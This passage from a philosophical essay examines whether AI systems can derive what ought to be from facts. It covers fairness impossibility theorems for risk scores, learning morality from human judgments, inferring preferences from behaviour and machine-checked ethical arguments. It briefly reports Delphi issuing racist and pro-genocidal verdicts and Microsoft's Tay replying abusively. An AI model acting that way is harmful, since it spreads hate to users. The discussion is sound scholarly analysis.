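This bridge premise extends "ought implies can" from single acts to combinations of acts, and it is more controversial than the original principle. Suppose someone has promised to be at two weddings on the same day. Some philosophers think he is required to attend each and does wrong whatever he does. They can accept that principles conflict without giving any of them up.

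The best-known recent conflict of this kind concerns COMPAS, a tool US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups, and both sets of figures were correct.

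Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why this was no coincidence. For any group of people, the following equation holds:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

- *p* is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- *PPV*, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who do reoffend.
- *FNR*, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk.
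- *FPR*, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool rates high risk.

Suppose a tool rates the risk of reoffending in two groups of 1,000 people. Half of group A reoffend, and a fifth of group B do. In both groups, 80 per cent of the people rated high risk reoffend (a PPV of 0.8), and the tool misses 20 per cent of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.2). In group A, 500 people reoffend and the tool catches 400 of them. Since those 400 are 80 per cent of everyone rated high risk, the tool rates 500 people high risk, 100 of them wrongly. The other 500 people in the group do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 100 out of 500, or 20 per cent. In group B, 200 people reoffend and the tool catches 160. It rates 200 people high risk, 40 of them wrongly. Since 800 people do not reoffend, the false positive rate is 5 per cent.

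The equation gives the same answers: 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for group A, and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. Someone who wants equal false positive rates has to let something else become unequal, for example in one of these ways:

| Equal in both groups | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| PPV 80%, FNR 20% | FPR 20% | FPR 5% |
| FPR 20%, FNR 20% | PPV 80% | PPV 50% |
| PPV 80%, FPR 5% | FNR 80% | FNR 20% |

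In the middle row, a high-risk rating is right four times out of five in group A but only half the time in group B. In the bottom row, the tool misses 400 of the 500 reoffenders in group A.

In the Broward County data the base rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, so a tool whose high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups had to have unequal error rates of some kind. The base rates come from records of who got into trouble with the law again, which can reflect how the police work as well as how people behave. The equation holds for any base rates, but it cannot correct for any effect of policing on them.

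### The theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a label. They consider three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups:* in each group, 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
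- *Balance for the positive class:* reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
- *Balance for the negative class:* people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A tool can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or its predictions are perfect. Let *x* be the average score of reoffenders and *y* the average score of everyone else. If both balance conditions hold, *x* and *y* are the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate *p*, so *px* + (1−*p*)*y* = *p*, which rearranges to *y* = *p*/(1−*p*) × (1−*x*). If the base rates differ, so does *p*/(1−*p*), and the equation can hold for both groups only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0. Every reoffender then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

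Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only if one of the two exceptions nearly holds. This result applies whether a computer produces the scores or a judge estimates the risks in her head.

These results are proofs, so a better-designed system can't get round them, although one might get round the experimental results on grammar. Better prediction can still make the conflict smaller. If the PPV in the example rises to 0.95 and the FNR falls to 0.05, the false positive rates become 5 per cent and 1.25 per cent, and the gap between them shrinks from 15 percentage points to 3.75.

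The theorems showed that ProPublica and Northpointe were judging whether COMPAS was biased by different standards, and that no imperfect tool could meet both while the base rates differed. Their disagreement had seemed like one that more data might settle, but they also had to decide which standard to give up, which is a normative question. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make no recommendation, and Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

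Her analysis shows why the answer may depend on how courts use the scores. Suppose everyone rated high risk gets three years in prison and everyone else gets one. If the false positive rate is 20 per cent in group A and 5 per cent in group B, people in group A who would not have reoffended serve on average about three and a half months longer than such people in group B. If a high-risk rating brought help with finding work instead of a longer sentence, the same imbalance might benefit group A.

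### Which standard should go?

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that most of the standards were never requirements of fairness. He imagines people who are each given a coin at random and randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Every coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses that chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above one half. It ignores the rooms, and nobody could predict better. Hedden thinks the algorithm is obviously fair.

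Now suppose room A contains 12 people whose coins have a 75 per cent chance of heads and 8 whose coins have a 12.5 per cent chance. In room B, 10 people have a 60 per cent chance and 10 have a 40 per cent chance. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads. The algorithm still does worse in room B:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
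| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |

This is because most coins in room A are easy to predict and those in room B are close to even. Hedden considers eleven statistical standards, and this fair algorithm violates ten of them, all but calibration within groups, even though the base rates are equal. The ten include equal PPV, which Northpointe used to defend COMPAS, and ProPublica's standard. If he is right, the theorems don't show that anyone has to be unfair, because the standards that conflict with calibration are not requirements of fairness.

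Hedden's argument relies on the judgment that the algorithm with the coins is fair, which is a moral judgment that the theorems don't supply. The judgment is hard to deny, and he uses it to reject general principles, as philosophers often do with judgments about cases. He doesn't claim that calibration is enough for fairness. An algorithm might also have to ignore which group people belong to, and even this can conflict with calibration. If the coins had no labels, but everyone in room A had a 10 per cent chance of heads and everyone in room B a 30 per cent chance, the only calibrated scores would depend on the room. Hedden would be inclined to let the algorithm use the room. Many people would be much less comfortable with this if the groups were races instead of rooms.

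He accepts that real groups differ from the people in his rooms. Nobody has oppressed the people in room A for centuries, and being in that room doesn't affect how their coins land. He also allows that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, such as a tool's indirect reliance on race. Where the unfairness lies in society or in how courts use the scores, he thinks it may be better to change those than to adjust the algorithm.

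*People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023), which summarises a reply that Hertweck co-wrote, makes the main objection, that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. The label on a coin gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, whereas a tool like COMPAS estimates a defendant's risk from what happened to other people who resemble him. He could reasonably object to being penalised for their behaviour, a complaint that nobody in Hedden's rooms has. This limits what we can conclude about courts from the coins, but it doesn't establish that equal error rates are the right remedy. Other philosophers have tried to defend that standard by reformulating it so that Hedden's counterexample no longer applies.

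The theorems also apply to human judgment, so the debate extends beyond software. *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* asks whether people who change their minds about fairness in algorithms should also revise their views of fairness elsewhere. Someone who decides that unequal false positive rates are acceptable in COMPAS would need a reason to object to the same rates in a judge's decisions.

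Comparing groups may also miss part of what is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes complaints that involve no comparison between people. In the worked example, a court could equalise the false positive rates by wrongly rating another 120 people in group B as high risk, but this would not help the 100 people in group A whom the tool had wrongly rated high risk.

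## Can a machine learn what should be from human judgments and behaviour?

Theorems about risk scores cannot settle which standard of fairness a court should give up. But people have views about this, as they do about most moral questions, and they constantly express them in what they say and do. A machine could collect far more of these views than any philosopher could, and some researchers have tried to teach machines morality from them. Whether this can work depends on how people's views relate to what is right, and on whether anyone can infer what people want from their behaviour.

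### Choices about driverless cars

In 2016 researchers at the MIT Media Lab launched the Moral Machine, an online game about driverless cars. Players saw accidents that a car could not avoid, and chose whom it would spare. The possible victims were pedestrians and passengers, and Inside Science reports that the researchers varied their gender, age, fitness and species. In 18 months the researchers collected nearly 40 million decisions. In one dilemma, players could spare either law-abiding bystanders or pedestrians who might be jaywalking, and according to MIT News most people spared the bystanders.

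Edmond Awad and colleagues published the results in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). The decisions came from 233 countries and territories, but only 130 countries supplied at least 100 responses. They found three large clusters of countries with different moral preferences, and the differences correlated with the countries' institutions and cultures. They said their results could help in "developing global, socially acceptable principles for machine ethics". Their manuscript had a bolder title, which included the phrase "the Path to Universal Machine Ethics".

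The Moral Machine experiment measured what players of an online game would have a car do in imagined accidents. This is useful to a manufacturer who wants to know which rules the public would tolerate, but it doesn't show which rule is right. If people in one cluster of countries would rather save a child, and people in another would rather save whoever is obeying the law, the data don't resolve the disagreement. Averaging the two preferences might produce a rule that nobody supports.

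### Delphi

In 2021 the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model that gives short moral verdicts, such as "it's good" or "it's rude", on situations that users type in. To build it, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues compiled 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments about everyday situations into the Commonsense Norm Bank, which they call a "moral textbook" for machines (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). They used it to train a model that could already answer common-sense questions.

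Delphi's verdicts change with the context. It labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It labels mowing the lawn late at night rude, unless you live in the middle of nowhere. When tested on Norm Bank situations it had not seen, Delphi gave the correct judgment 92.8 per cent of the time. GPT-3, a general-purpose model from 2020, scored 60.2 per cent.

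"Correct" here means the verdict matched the crowd's. If most of the crowd was wrong about something, Delphi would score higher by repeating the mistake.

The public sent Delphi more than four million queries. Carnegie Council reports that Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's own children as reasonable, $15,000 and $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Other visitors got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts, and within days the website had a disclaimer.

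The researchers criticised Delphi too. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* quotes them as saying that being in a hurry should never be an acceptable reason for running a red light. They also tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which, like the rule about red lights, is a moral standard. If Delphi's only job were to report what people think, it could be wrong only by misreporting their views.

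Zeerak Talat and colleagues made a similar objection in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021). Jiang and colleagues had called their approach descriptive, but Talat and colleagues reply that a model that issues moral judgments "cannot avoid creating and reinforcing norms", even if the Norm Bank were a representative sample of moral opinion. They also point out that Jiang and colleagues list four stages of a machine ethics system, the last of which is "judge". Delphi's wording supports the objection. It outputs "it's wrong" rather than "most people in our sample would call this wrong", so a user will naturally read the output as a verdict.

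In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues discuss whether generating ethical judgments reinforces norms. They present Delphi as the first half of the search for reflective equilibrium. Delphi supplies the common sense, and the other half is theory, which sometimes requires people to reject a common belief because it is unjust. They also argue that leaving morality out of AI systems isn't neutral, because these systems already make decisions with moral implications, for example when they screen job applicants.

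These replies are sensible, but they concede most of the critics' argument. If people sometimes have to reject common beliefs for the sake of justice, no collection of common beliefs can establish what is right. The title of the journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), no longer includes the question of whether machines can learn morality.

### Does imitating people commit a fallacy?

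Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, think "Opinions about a Machine" would be a more accurate name for the Moral Machine. They say that researchers who have machines imitate people commit the naturalistic fallacy. Moore used this term for a mistake about definitions, but here it means drawing a normative conclusion from purely descriptive premises, as in "Few people tell the truth. Therefore, not telling the truth is ethical."

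A machine's values are *mimetic* if it gets them by imitating what people do, say or prefer, and *anchored* if its developers tie them to things that matter in themselves, such as honesty or health. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest except in well-known cases, such as when a madman with a gun asks where your spouse is.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from people on Twitter, who sent it racist and misogynistic messages. It soon began to reply in kind, and Microsoft shut it down. A robotic wheelchair that learned from pedestrians behaved much better, keeping to the right as they did. But Kim and colleagues point out that these pedestrians happened to be considerate, and that the same method might have produced a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York street.

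Neither machine committed a fallacy, because the data caused its behaviour rather than serving as premises in an argument. The developer would commit one if she concluded that her machine behaves well just because it behaves as people do.

She could avoid the fallacy by adding a bridge premise, such as "machines ought to have our values". Kim and colleagues grant that this makes the argument valid, but they reject the premise because most people cheat a little, and machines that copied them would do harm. They also think the premise is self-defeating, because people do not want the values they observe in others, even for themselves.

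These are good reasons not to build machines that *behave* as people do, but weaker reasons not to give machines the values people hold on reflection. A man who cheats on his taxes may sincerely believe that cheating is wrong, and a machine could learn this from what he says. And when people reject the values they see in others, it is normally because of their own values.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) reply differently in *Taking Principles Seriously*. They say that with the added premise the problem will "pop up again at a deeper level", because one can ask what facts justify concluding that machines ought to imitate us perfectly. On their own view, facts alone could not justify this, but that is true of every normative premise, including theirs. One of their principles is that an action is ethical only if the agent can rationally believe that his reasons for it are consistent with everyone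 who has those reasons acting the same way. Suppose a thief takes a watch from a shop because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons did the same, the shop would install security and he could not get away with it, so the theft fails the test.

Kim and colleagues defend this principle with ethical arguments, and people who want machines to learn from human judgment can defend their premise the same way. The 2021 paper concedes that learning norms from experience doesn't automatically commit the fallacy, particularly if ethical principles validate what the machine learns.

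Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that we can't work out what we ought to do just by studying what people do or believe, because people could be mistaken. Some researchers hope to avoid choosing moral principles by having a machine imitate a moral expert, by having it infer values from large datasets, or by simulating evolution and keeping the most moral agents. Gabriel replies that they still have to decide who the expert is, whether the data should include the behaviour of sociopaths, and what makes one agent more moral than another.

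He also gives three reasons not to rely on *revealed preferences*, the preferences people show by their choices:

- People choose things that harm them, for instance because they are addicted.
- They have preferences about how other people live, and some of these are malicious.
- People who have had few opportunities may learn to want very little.

A machine might correctly predict that a woman whose family never let her go to school will turn down a place at college, but this does not show that she is better off without it. Gabriel thinks that machines can learn something from people, but that data from people cannot solve the problem "by itself". He would rather look for fair ways to choose principles than for the true moral theory.

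### Ratings and constitutions

Spizzirri doubts that people's recorded choices can show what is right, and also objects to how companies combine those choices when they train chatbots. In training from human feedback, developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which replies annotators will prefer, then use its scores to train the chatbot.

The reward model must turn conflicting preferences into a single score. Suppose three annotators compare a gentle reply about someone's drinking with a blunt one. Two choose the gentle reply because it is kind, and the third chooses the blunt one because it is honest. If the developers go by the majority, the reward model learns to score the gentle reply higher, and the score doesn't reflect the third annotator's reason. Spizzirri thinks there may be no correct way to combine such judgments. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin,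 who held that values such as liberty and equality often cannot be measured on a common scale.

Developers who train a model on a written constitution might seem to avoid the gap, since they state their norms openly. The model criticises its own replies in light of the principles and learns from the revised versions. Spizzirri argues that it learns only which revisions count as compliant, not what the principles mean. But the training method alone doesn't establish this. Some law students may learn only which essays get good marks, but we can't tell that from the fact that their essays were marked.

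His answer to moral realists is stronger. Even if people's choices partly reflect moral facts, developers would need some way to know that a system had learned those facts and not the biases of the people in the sample.

### Stating the missing premise

Developers can openly assume a normative framework and use data only to fill in the details. In *assistance games*, for example, they build in the assumption that a person has a utility function. The machine starts out uncertain about that function and learns about it by interacting with her. Spizzirri says this "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it". He is right, but this is hardly a criticism, because it is legitimate to argue from facts combined with a stated normative premise.

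Kim and colleagues spell out one argument of this kind. Other researchers had used Moral Machine data to build a voting system for driverless cars, which, on Kim and colleagues' account, relies on the following reasoning:

1. People collectively gave the most points to saving the passenger.
2. *Bridge premise:* The option with the most points is the right thing to do.
3. So saving the passenger is the right thing to do.

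The points come from a Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. The argument is valid, but Kim and colleagues doubt the bridge premise. In 1838 Pennsylvania's constitutional convention voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote, and the result did not make doing so right.

Once someone has stated the premise, others can see what to challenge and which data would be relevant, since relevance depends on the premise.

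| Bridge premise | Data it makes relevant | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People ought to follow useful local conventions | How people behave | The convention harms someone |
| Other things being equal, people ought to get what they want | What people want | They want something harmful or malicious, or have learned to want too little |
| What most people judge to be right usually is right | People's moral judgments | Most people share a prejudice |

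The wheelchair case requires only the premise about conventions. Kim and colleagues give a similar example. In some parts of the world, drivers join a busy road without waiting for a gap, because other drivers expect it and make room. Whether it is acceptable for a driverless car to do this depends partly on what local drivers think, so it would be right for a machine to learn from them. Treating Delphi's verdicts as moral advice requires the much more controversial premise about moral judgments.

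In *AI, Hume and a guillotine*, De Abreu Duarte uses an algorithm for evaluating PhD candidates to show what can happen when nobody states the premise about what ought to be. Its developers trained it on thousands of past applications with photographs, and it learned to treat high grades, a top university and being white as marks of a good candidate. The algorithm only went from one "is" to another, by predicting whom the university would choose from whom it had chosen before. The "ought" comes in when the university assumes that the people it chose in the past were the best ones. If the staff had written down "we ought to admit whoever our predecessors would have admitted", somebody would probably have objected.

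### What does the cake-eater want?

The premise that people ought to get what they want is only useful if someone can find out what they want. People's behaviour does not reveal this without further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

Their theorem is about *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, developers give a machine rewards and it learns how to behave. In the inverse version, a machine observes someone's behaviour and tries to infer her rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using three things:

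- A *reward function* R gives a number to every action in every situation, which represents how much she wants it.
- A *policy* π lists what she does in every situation.
- A *planner* p turns the reward function into the policy, so that p(R) = π. It contains all her rationality and all her biases.

An observer sees only the policy and has to work out both the planner and the reward function from it. This is like trying to find two numbers from their sum alone.

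Suppose a woman always takes the cake when someone offers her cake or an apple. At least three descriptions fit her behaviour:

| | Reward for cake | Reward for apple | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | 0 | Takes whatever has the highest reward |
| Perfectly mistaken cake-hater | −1 | 0 | Takes whatever has the lowest reward |
| Creature of reflex | 0 | 0 | Takes the cake whatever the rewards are |

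We can construct these versions for any behaviour, however complicated. The cake-lover's version gives a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The other versions reverse the signs or set all the rewards to zero. More observation wouldn't help, because the theorem assumes that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. Asking her wouldn't help either, because answering is another action, and the cake-hater would get that wrong too.

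Every reward function fits a person's behaviour if we choose the right planner, because a planner can produce that behaviour whatever the rewards are. For example, the person could want only to collect stamps and be very bad at getting them.

A machine that wanted to help her should bring cake to the cake-lover and hide it from the cake-hater, and for the creature of reflex it makes no difference. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show how badly such a machine might do. Its *regret* is the difference between the best it could have done for her and what it did. If Reg(π, R) is the regret of a machine that follows policy π when her true reward function is R, then for any π:

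max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × (max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R))

So without further assumptions, the machine can't guarantee that its regret will be less than half the maximum. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1. If the machine brings her cake when cake is worth −1 to her and an apple is worth 1, its regret is 2, the maximum. If it tosses a coin to choose between them, its expected regret is 1, half the maximum, whichever she prefers.

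### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists constantly face the problem that many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The perfectly mistaken cake-hater seems contrived, so we might expect a preference for simplicity to rule her out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how complex a description is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, its *Kolmogorov complexity*. They then argue as follows:

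1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function that fit the woman's behaviour can easily compute the behaviour from them. So a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
2. Each description in the table needs only a program for her behaviour and a few extra lines, such as "give a reward of 1 to whatever she does".
3. So all three are about as simple as any description that fits.

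A realistic description would probably be longer. Perhaps the woman likes cake, wants to lose weight, and gives in more often when she is tired. A full description has to specify how far she falls short of what she wants in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full description would have to get such details right. They offer this part of the argument only as a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined a reasonable description.

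"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" shows that a preference for simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. A program can describe a person's behaviour as a set of rewards and a planner that chooses actions based on them. If the sign of every reward is reversed, and the planner reverses them back before it chooses, the behaviour is the same and the program is longer only by the instructions to reverse. This works for any description that fits the behaviour, including the true one.

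Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true description is a single symbol. But the result holds in any language that can briefly express operations like reversing a sign. Armstrong and Mindermann also find that measures that count a program's running time as well as its length do not solve the problem.

Looking inside someone's head might help. They imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is playing as confidently as if he had it. She calls. She may want his money and expect to win because the odds favour her. Or she may be attracted to Bob, believe from his confidence that he has the better hand, and call because she expects to lose and hopes this will flatter him. We could tell which by reading the steps of her reasoning, but only if we knew what each step meant, and working that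 out for a human brain is a hard problem in itself.

Armstrong and Mindermann call their theorem an instance of the is–ought problem. The comparison is helpful but not exact. Inferring what the woman wants from her behaviour requires an extra premise, as inferring an "ought" from an "is" does, but what she wants is also a fact about her. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises *normative assumptions* because they concern what counts as acting reasonably and what counts as a mistake. One might be that people seldom do the exact opposite of what they want. Since people constantly judge what others want and often agree, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such assumptions and cannot have learned them from observation alone.

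A machine that learns from behaviour therefore faces both problems. With the right assumptions, it may work out that the woman wants cake, but it needs another premise to conclude that it ought to bring her some.

### What later work allows

A machine can learn more if it starts with assumptions about how people err. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that we can deduce a person's preferences if we know both her behaviour and how she departs from rationality. In the cake example, this works if we know that she always takes what she most wants, or that she always takes what she least wants. But it fails if we know that she takes cake by reflex, because then her taking it is no evidence of what she wants.

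People also get better at pursuing what they want. Someone new to a city may take a slow route to work because she doesn't know the fast one, and it would be wrong to conclude that she enjoys the journey. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer preferences from people who are still learning. In one version of their model, the learner's choices become, on average, about as good as those of the best fixed strategy. In the other, she comes to choose better options more often than worse ones, though not every time. For each version, they prove either that certain inference methods have guarantees or that such guarantees are impossible. Both versions assume that the learner improves, which rules out the perfectly mistaken cake-hater, who would keep eating cake forever.

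Even with a fairly realistic model of human error, a machine may not be able to infer enough about people's preferences from their behaviour. Many people would choose two slices of cake in eight days over one slice in seven, but one slice today over two tomorrow. Economists call this *hyperbolic discounting*. Researchers usually assume *exponential* discounting, in which each day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, so a preference like this would not change as the day approached. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that when people do not discount exponentially, inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot infer enough about their preferences to identify the best policy for them.

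A reward function may also be a poor way to describe what people want. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that the usual kind depends only on the present situation and action. Whether handing over five dollars keeps a promise depends on what someone said last week, so this kind of reward function can't easily represent a desire to keep promises. A single number also can't represent a choice between a career and a friendship if the person neither prefers one nor considers them equally good. The paper adds that researchers use "reward" for preferences, goals, intentions, desires and values. A smoker may desire a cigarette but value her health, and a machine that records only how much she smokes will miss the conflict.

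### Predicting what people would want on reflection

A machine might predict what people would want if they thought about it properly, instead of learning what they want now. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known proposal of this kind in 2004 and called it *coherent extrapolated volition*. The machine would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act on these wishes where they agreed.

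In a simple case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew this he would ask for box B, so that is the box to give him. The reasoning behind the whole proposal is similar:

1. If people knew more and reflected well, they would agree in wanting a certain thing.
2. *Bridge premise:* A machine ought to do what people would agree in wanting under those conditions.
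3. So a machine ought to do that thing.

The first premise is a factual claim about what would happen, though the prediction might be impossible to make in practice. The prediction has to start from what people want now, so it needs the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. For example, the cake-lover might reflect and decide to eat cake only on Sundays, whereas the cake-hater might realise her mistake and never touch it again.

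The second premise is normative, and Fred's case makes it look much less controversial than it is, because he would obviously thank anyone who corrected him. Consider a devout farmer who wants his village to keep its church. Suppose the machine correctly predicts that after a century of studying philosophy and history, he would lose his faith and no longer care about the church. He might believe this prediction and say he doesn't want to become that person. Knowing more would then conflict with being the person he wishes to be, and someone has to decide which matters more.

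Yudkowsky would settle this by extrapolating people's wishes in the way people would want. But wishes about how to reflect are values too, and Spizzirri argues that people disagree about these as much as about anything else. Either someone makes an arbitrary choice at some point, or the question comes up again each time. Spizzirri may be too pessimistic, since people might come to agree about how to reflect. But they might also settle on several methods, each of which seems best to the people who use it.

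Gabriel discusses a simpler version, in which a machine does what a person would want if she were rational and informed. He says this approach is no longer strictly empirical, because someone has to choose how to correct her actual preferences. Like Hume, he thinks that information and good reasoning are compatible with harmful aims. A man who enjoys humiliating people might use better information to do it more effectively. Constructivists could reply that the conditions should include impartiality, while realists would treat even an impartial person's wishes as at most evidence of what should be.

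Yudkowsky's requirement that people's wishes agree would probably stop the machine from helping this man, because his victims would not share his wish. But the requirement protects only those whose wishes the machine consults, and Yudkowsky proposed to consult humans. Suppose every human, after perfect reflection, still cared nothing about the suffering of fish. The machine would then do nothing for fish, and anyone who thinks fish matter could accept its prediction of what humans would want and still say that it was doing wrong.

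## How well do computers handle philosophical arguments today?

No record of what humans want can show whether people ought to care about fish. Someone who thinks they should has to argue for it, and computers can now help. They are extremely reliable at checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises. They can also judge whether an objection succeeds and write arguments, but it is much harder to measure how well they do this.

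### Gewirth's argument in a proof assistant

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs. The user writes the premises, the conclusion and the steps between them in a formal language, and the program accepts a step only if the rules of logic allow it. Mathematicians use proof assistants because people easily overlook gaps in long proofs. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) used the proof assistant Isabelle to check an argument in ethics.

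The argument comes from the American philosopher Alan Gewirth (1912–2004). He claimed that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that every agent has rights to freedom and wellbeing, and contradicts herself if she doesn't. The main steps are roughly as follows:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose that I have chosen.
2. So my purpose is good, in the sense that I value it.
3. I need freedom and wellbeing to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
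4. So my freedom and wellbeing are necessary goods, at least for me.
5. So I have a right to my freedom and wellbeing.
6. So every agent has a right to freedom and wellbeing.

Suppose a woman wants to open a bakery. She can't do it if somebody locks her up or she is starving, and the same would be true if she wanted to do something else. Gewirth concludes that she must claim a right to freedom and wellbeing. Since her only reason for claiming it is that she is an agent, she must grant the same right to all other agents.

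If this argument worked, Gewirth would have derived a conclusion about rights from facts about acting. Beyleveld (2012), in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights*, acknowledges that the claim has met with "widespread scepticism". The scepticism is understandable, since few people would conclude that a bank robber on the run has a right to his freedom just because he needs it to spend the money.

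Gewirth's argument describes what each agent must say from her own point of view, so to translate it, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller borrowed the philosopher David Kaplan's logic for words like "I". In this logic, a sentence is valid if it is true whenever anyone utters it. "I am here now" is valid, even though the speaker could have been somewhere else. They combined this with a deontic logic, which deals with obligation, and used Nitpick, a program that searches for counterexamples, to check that the combination didn't let anyone conclude that whatever is the case ought to be. Nitpick found a situation in which something is the case without being obligatory, so that conclusion doesn't follow.

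They also had to check that the axioms of the logic did not contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. Finding a single model in which all the axioms are true is enough to show this. According to *Theory GewirthArgument*, the annotated code of the proof, one program surprisingly failed to find such a model, but another, Nitpick, found one.

### What the computer confirmed

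Isabelle confirmed that Gewirth's conclusion follows from the premises in the code. These include several that the short version above leaves out:

- Whatever an agent acts for is good for her, and so is whatever she needs in order to achieve it.
- If something is necessarily good for an agent, and it is possible, then it ought to be the case.
- If something ought to be the case, then it ought to be possible.
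- Anyone who is an agent is essentially an agent.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added the premise about being essentially an agent to make the argument valid. Given these premises, freedom and wellbeing are necessarily good for every agent, so every agent ought to have them. It therefore ought to be possible for her to have them. In the formal version, someone interferes with an agent's freedom and wellbeing exactly when it is impossible for her to have them. So nobody ought to interfere, which is what it means for her to have a right to them.

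The "ought" enters with the premise that whatever is necessarily good for an agent ought to be the case. Because the proof assumes this bridge premise, it doesn't cross the is–ought gap. An egoist would also object to the premise, because "good" here means good *for a particular agent*, whereas "ought" is not relative to anyone. He can agree that the baker's freedom is good for the baker but deny that she ought to have it. The computer can't settle this disagreement, because it is about whether to accept a premise.

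A defender of Gewirth could reply that nobody can be an agent without accepting the premise, at least in her own case. But then the dispute is about what being an agent commits people to, and a proof assistant can't resolve that any more than it can resolve the dispute over what promising commits people to in Searle's argument.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller claim to have found and fixed some minor problems in Gewirth's argument, though they say they are not trying to defend him. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) reports that the steps of the formal proof match his own. This is useful to both sides because, after decades of arguing about whether the conclusion follows, critics can say which of the listed premises they reject.

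The same point applies to András Kornai's 2014 proposal to use Gewirth's principle to keep advanced AI safe. Under the proposal, a machine that recognised itself and humans as agents would have to respect human rights or contradict itself. However, it could avoid the contradiction by rejecting the bridge premise. Even a machine that accepted the whole proof might not act on it, since plenty of people do things they believe they ought not to do.

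Computers can sometimes show that a set of premises is unacceptable. The logician Kurt Gödel left a formal argument for the existence of God. In a 2016 paper cited in *Many Logics, One Methodology* (2026), Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo reported that an automated prover had found a contradiction in Gödel's original premises, which apparently no person had noticed before. They called the discovery a "success story for AI in metaphysics". It didn't establish whether God exists, though, and Dana Scott's slightly different version of the premises is consistent.

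### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Most philosophical arguments are written in ordinary prose, which language models can read but proof assistants can't. The models' assessments of these arguments are hard to score, because questions such as whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory have no *ground truth*, an independently known correct answer. Cooper and colleagues try to get around this by having people rate arguments instead of conclusions. A utilitarian and her critic may never agree about the theory, but they can agree that the trolley problem is a sensible objection to it, and that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is irrelevant if she has limited the theory to finite cases.

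Their dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 positions, about half of them written by AI models. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

- *Centrality:* how important the point it attacks is to the position.
- *Strength:* how successful the attack is.
- *Correctness:* how far its claims are true.
- *Clarity:* how unambiguous it is after careful reading.
- *Dead weight:* how much of it has nothing to do with criticising the position.
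- *Single issue:* how far it sticks to one problem.
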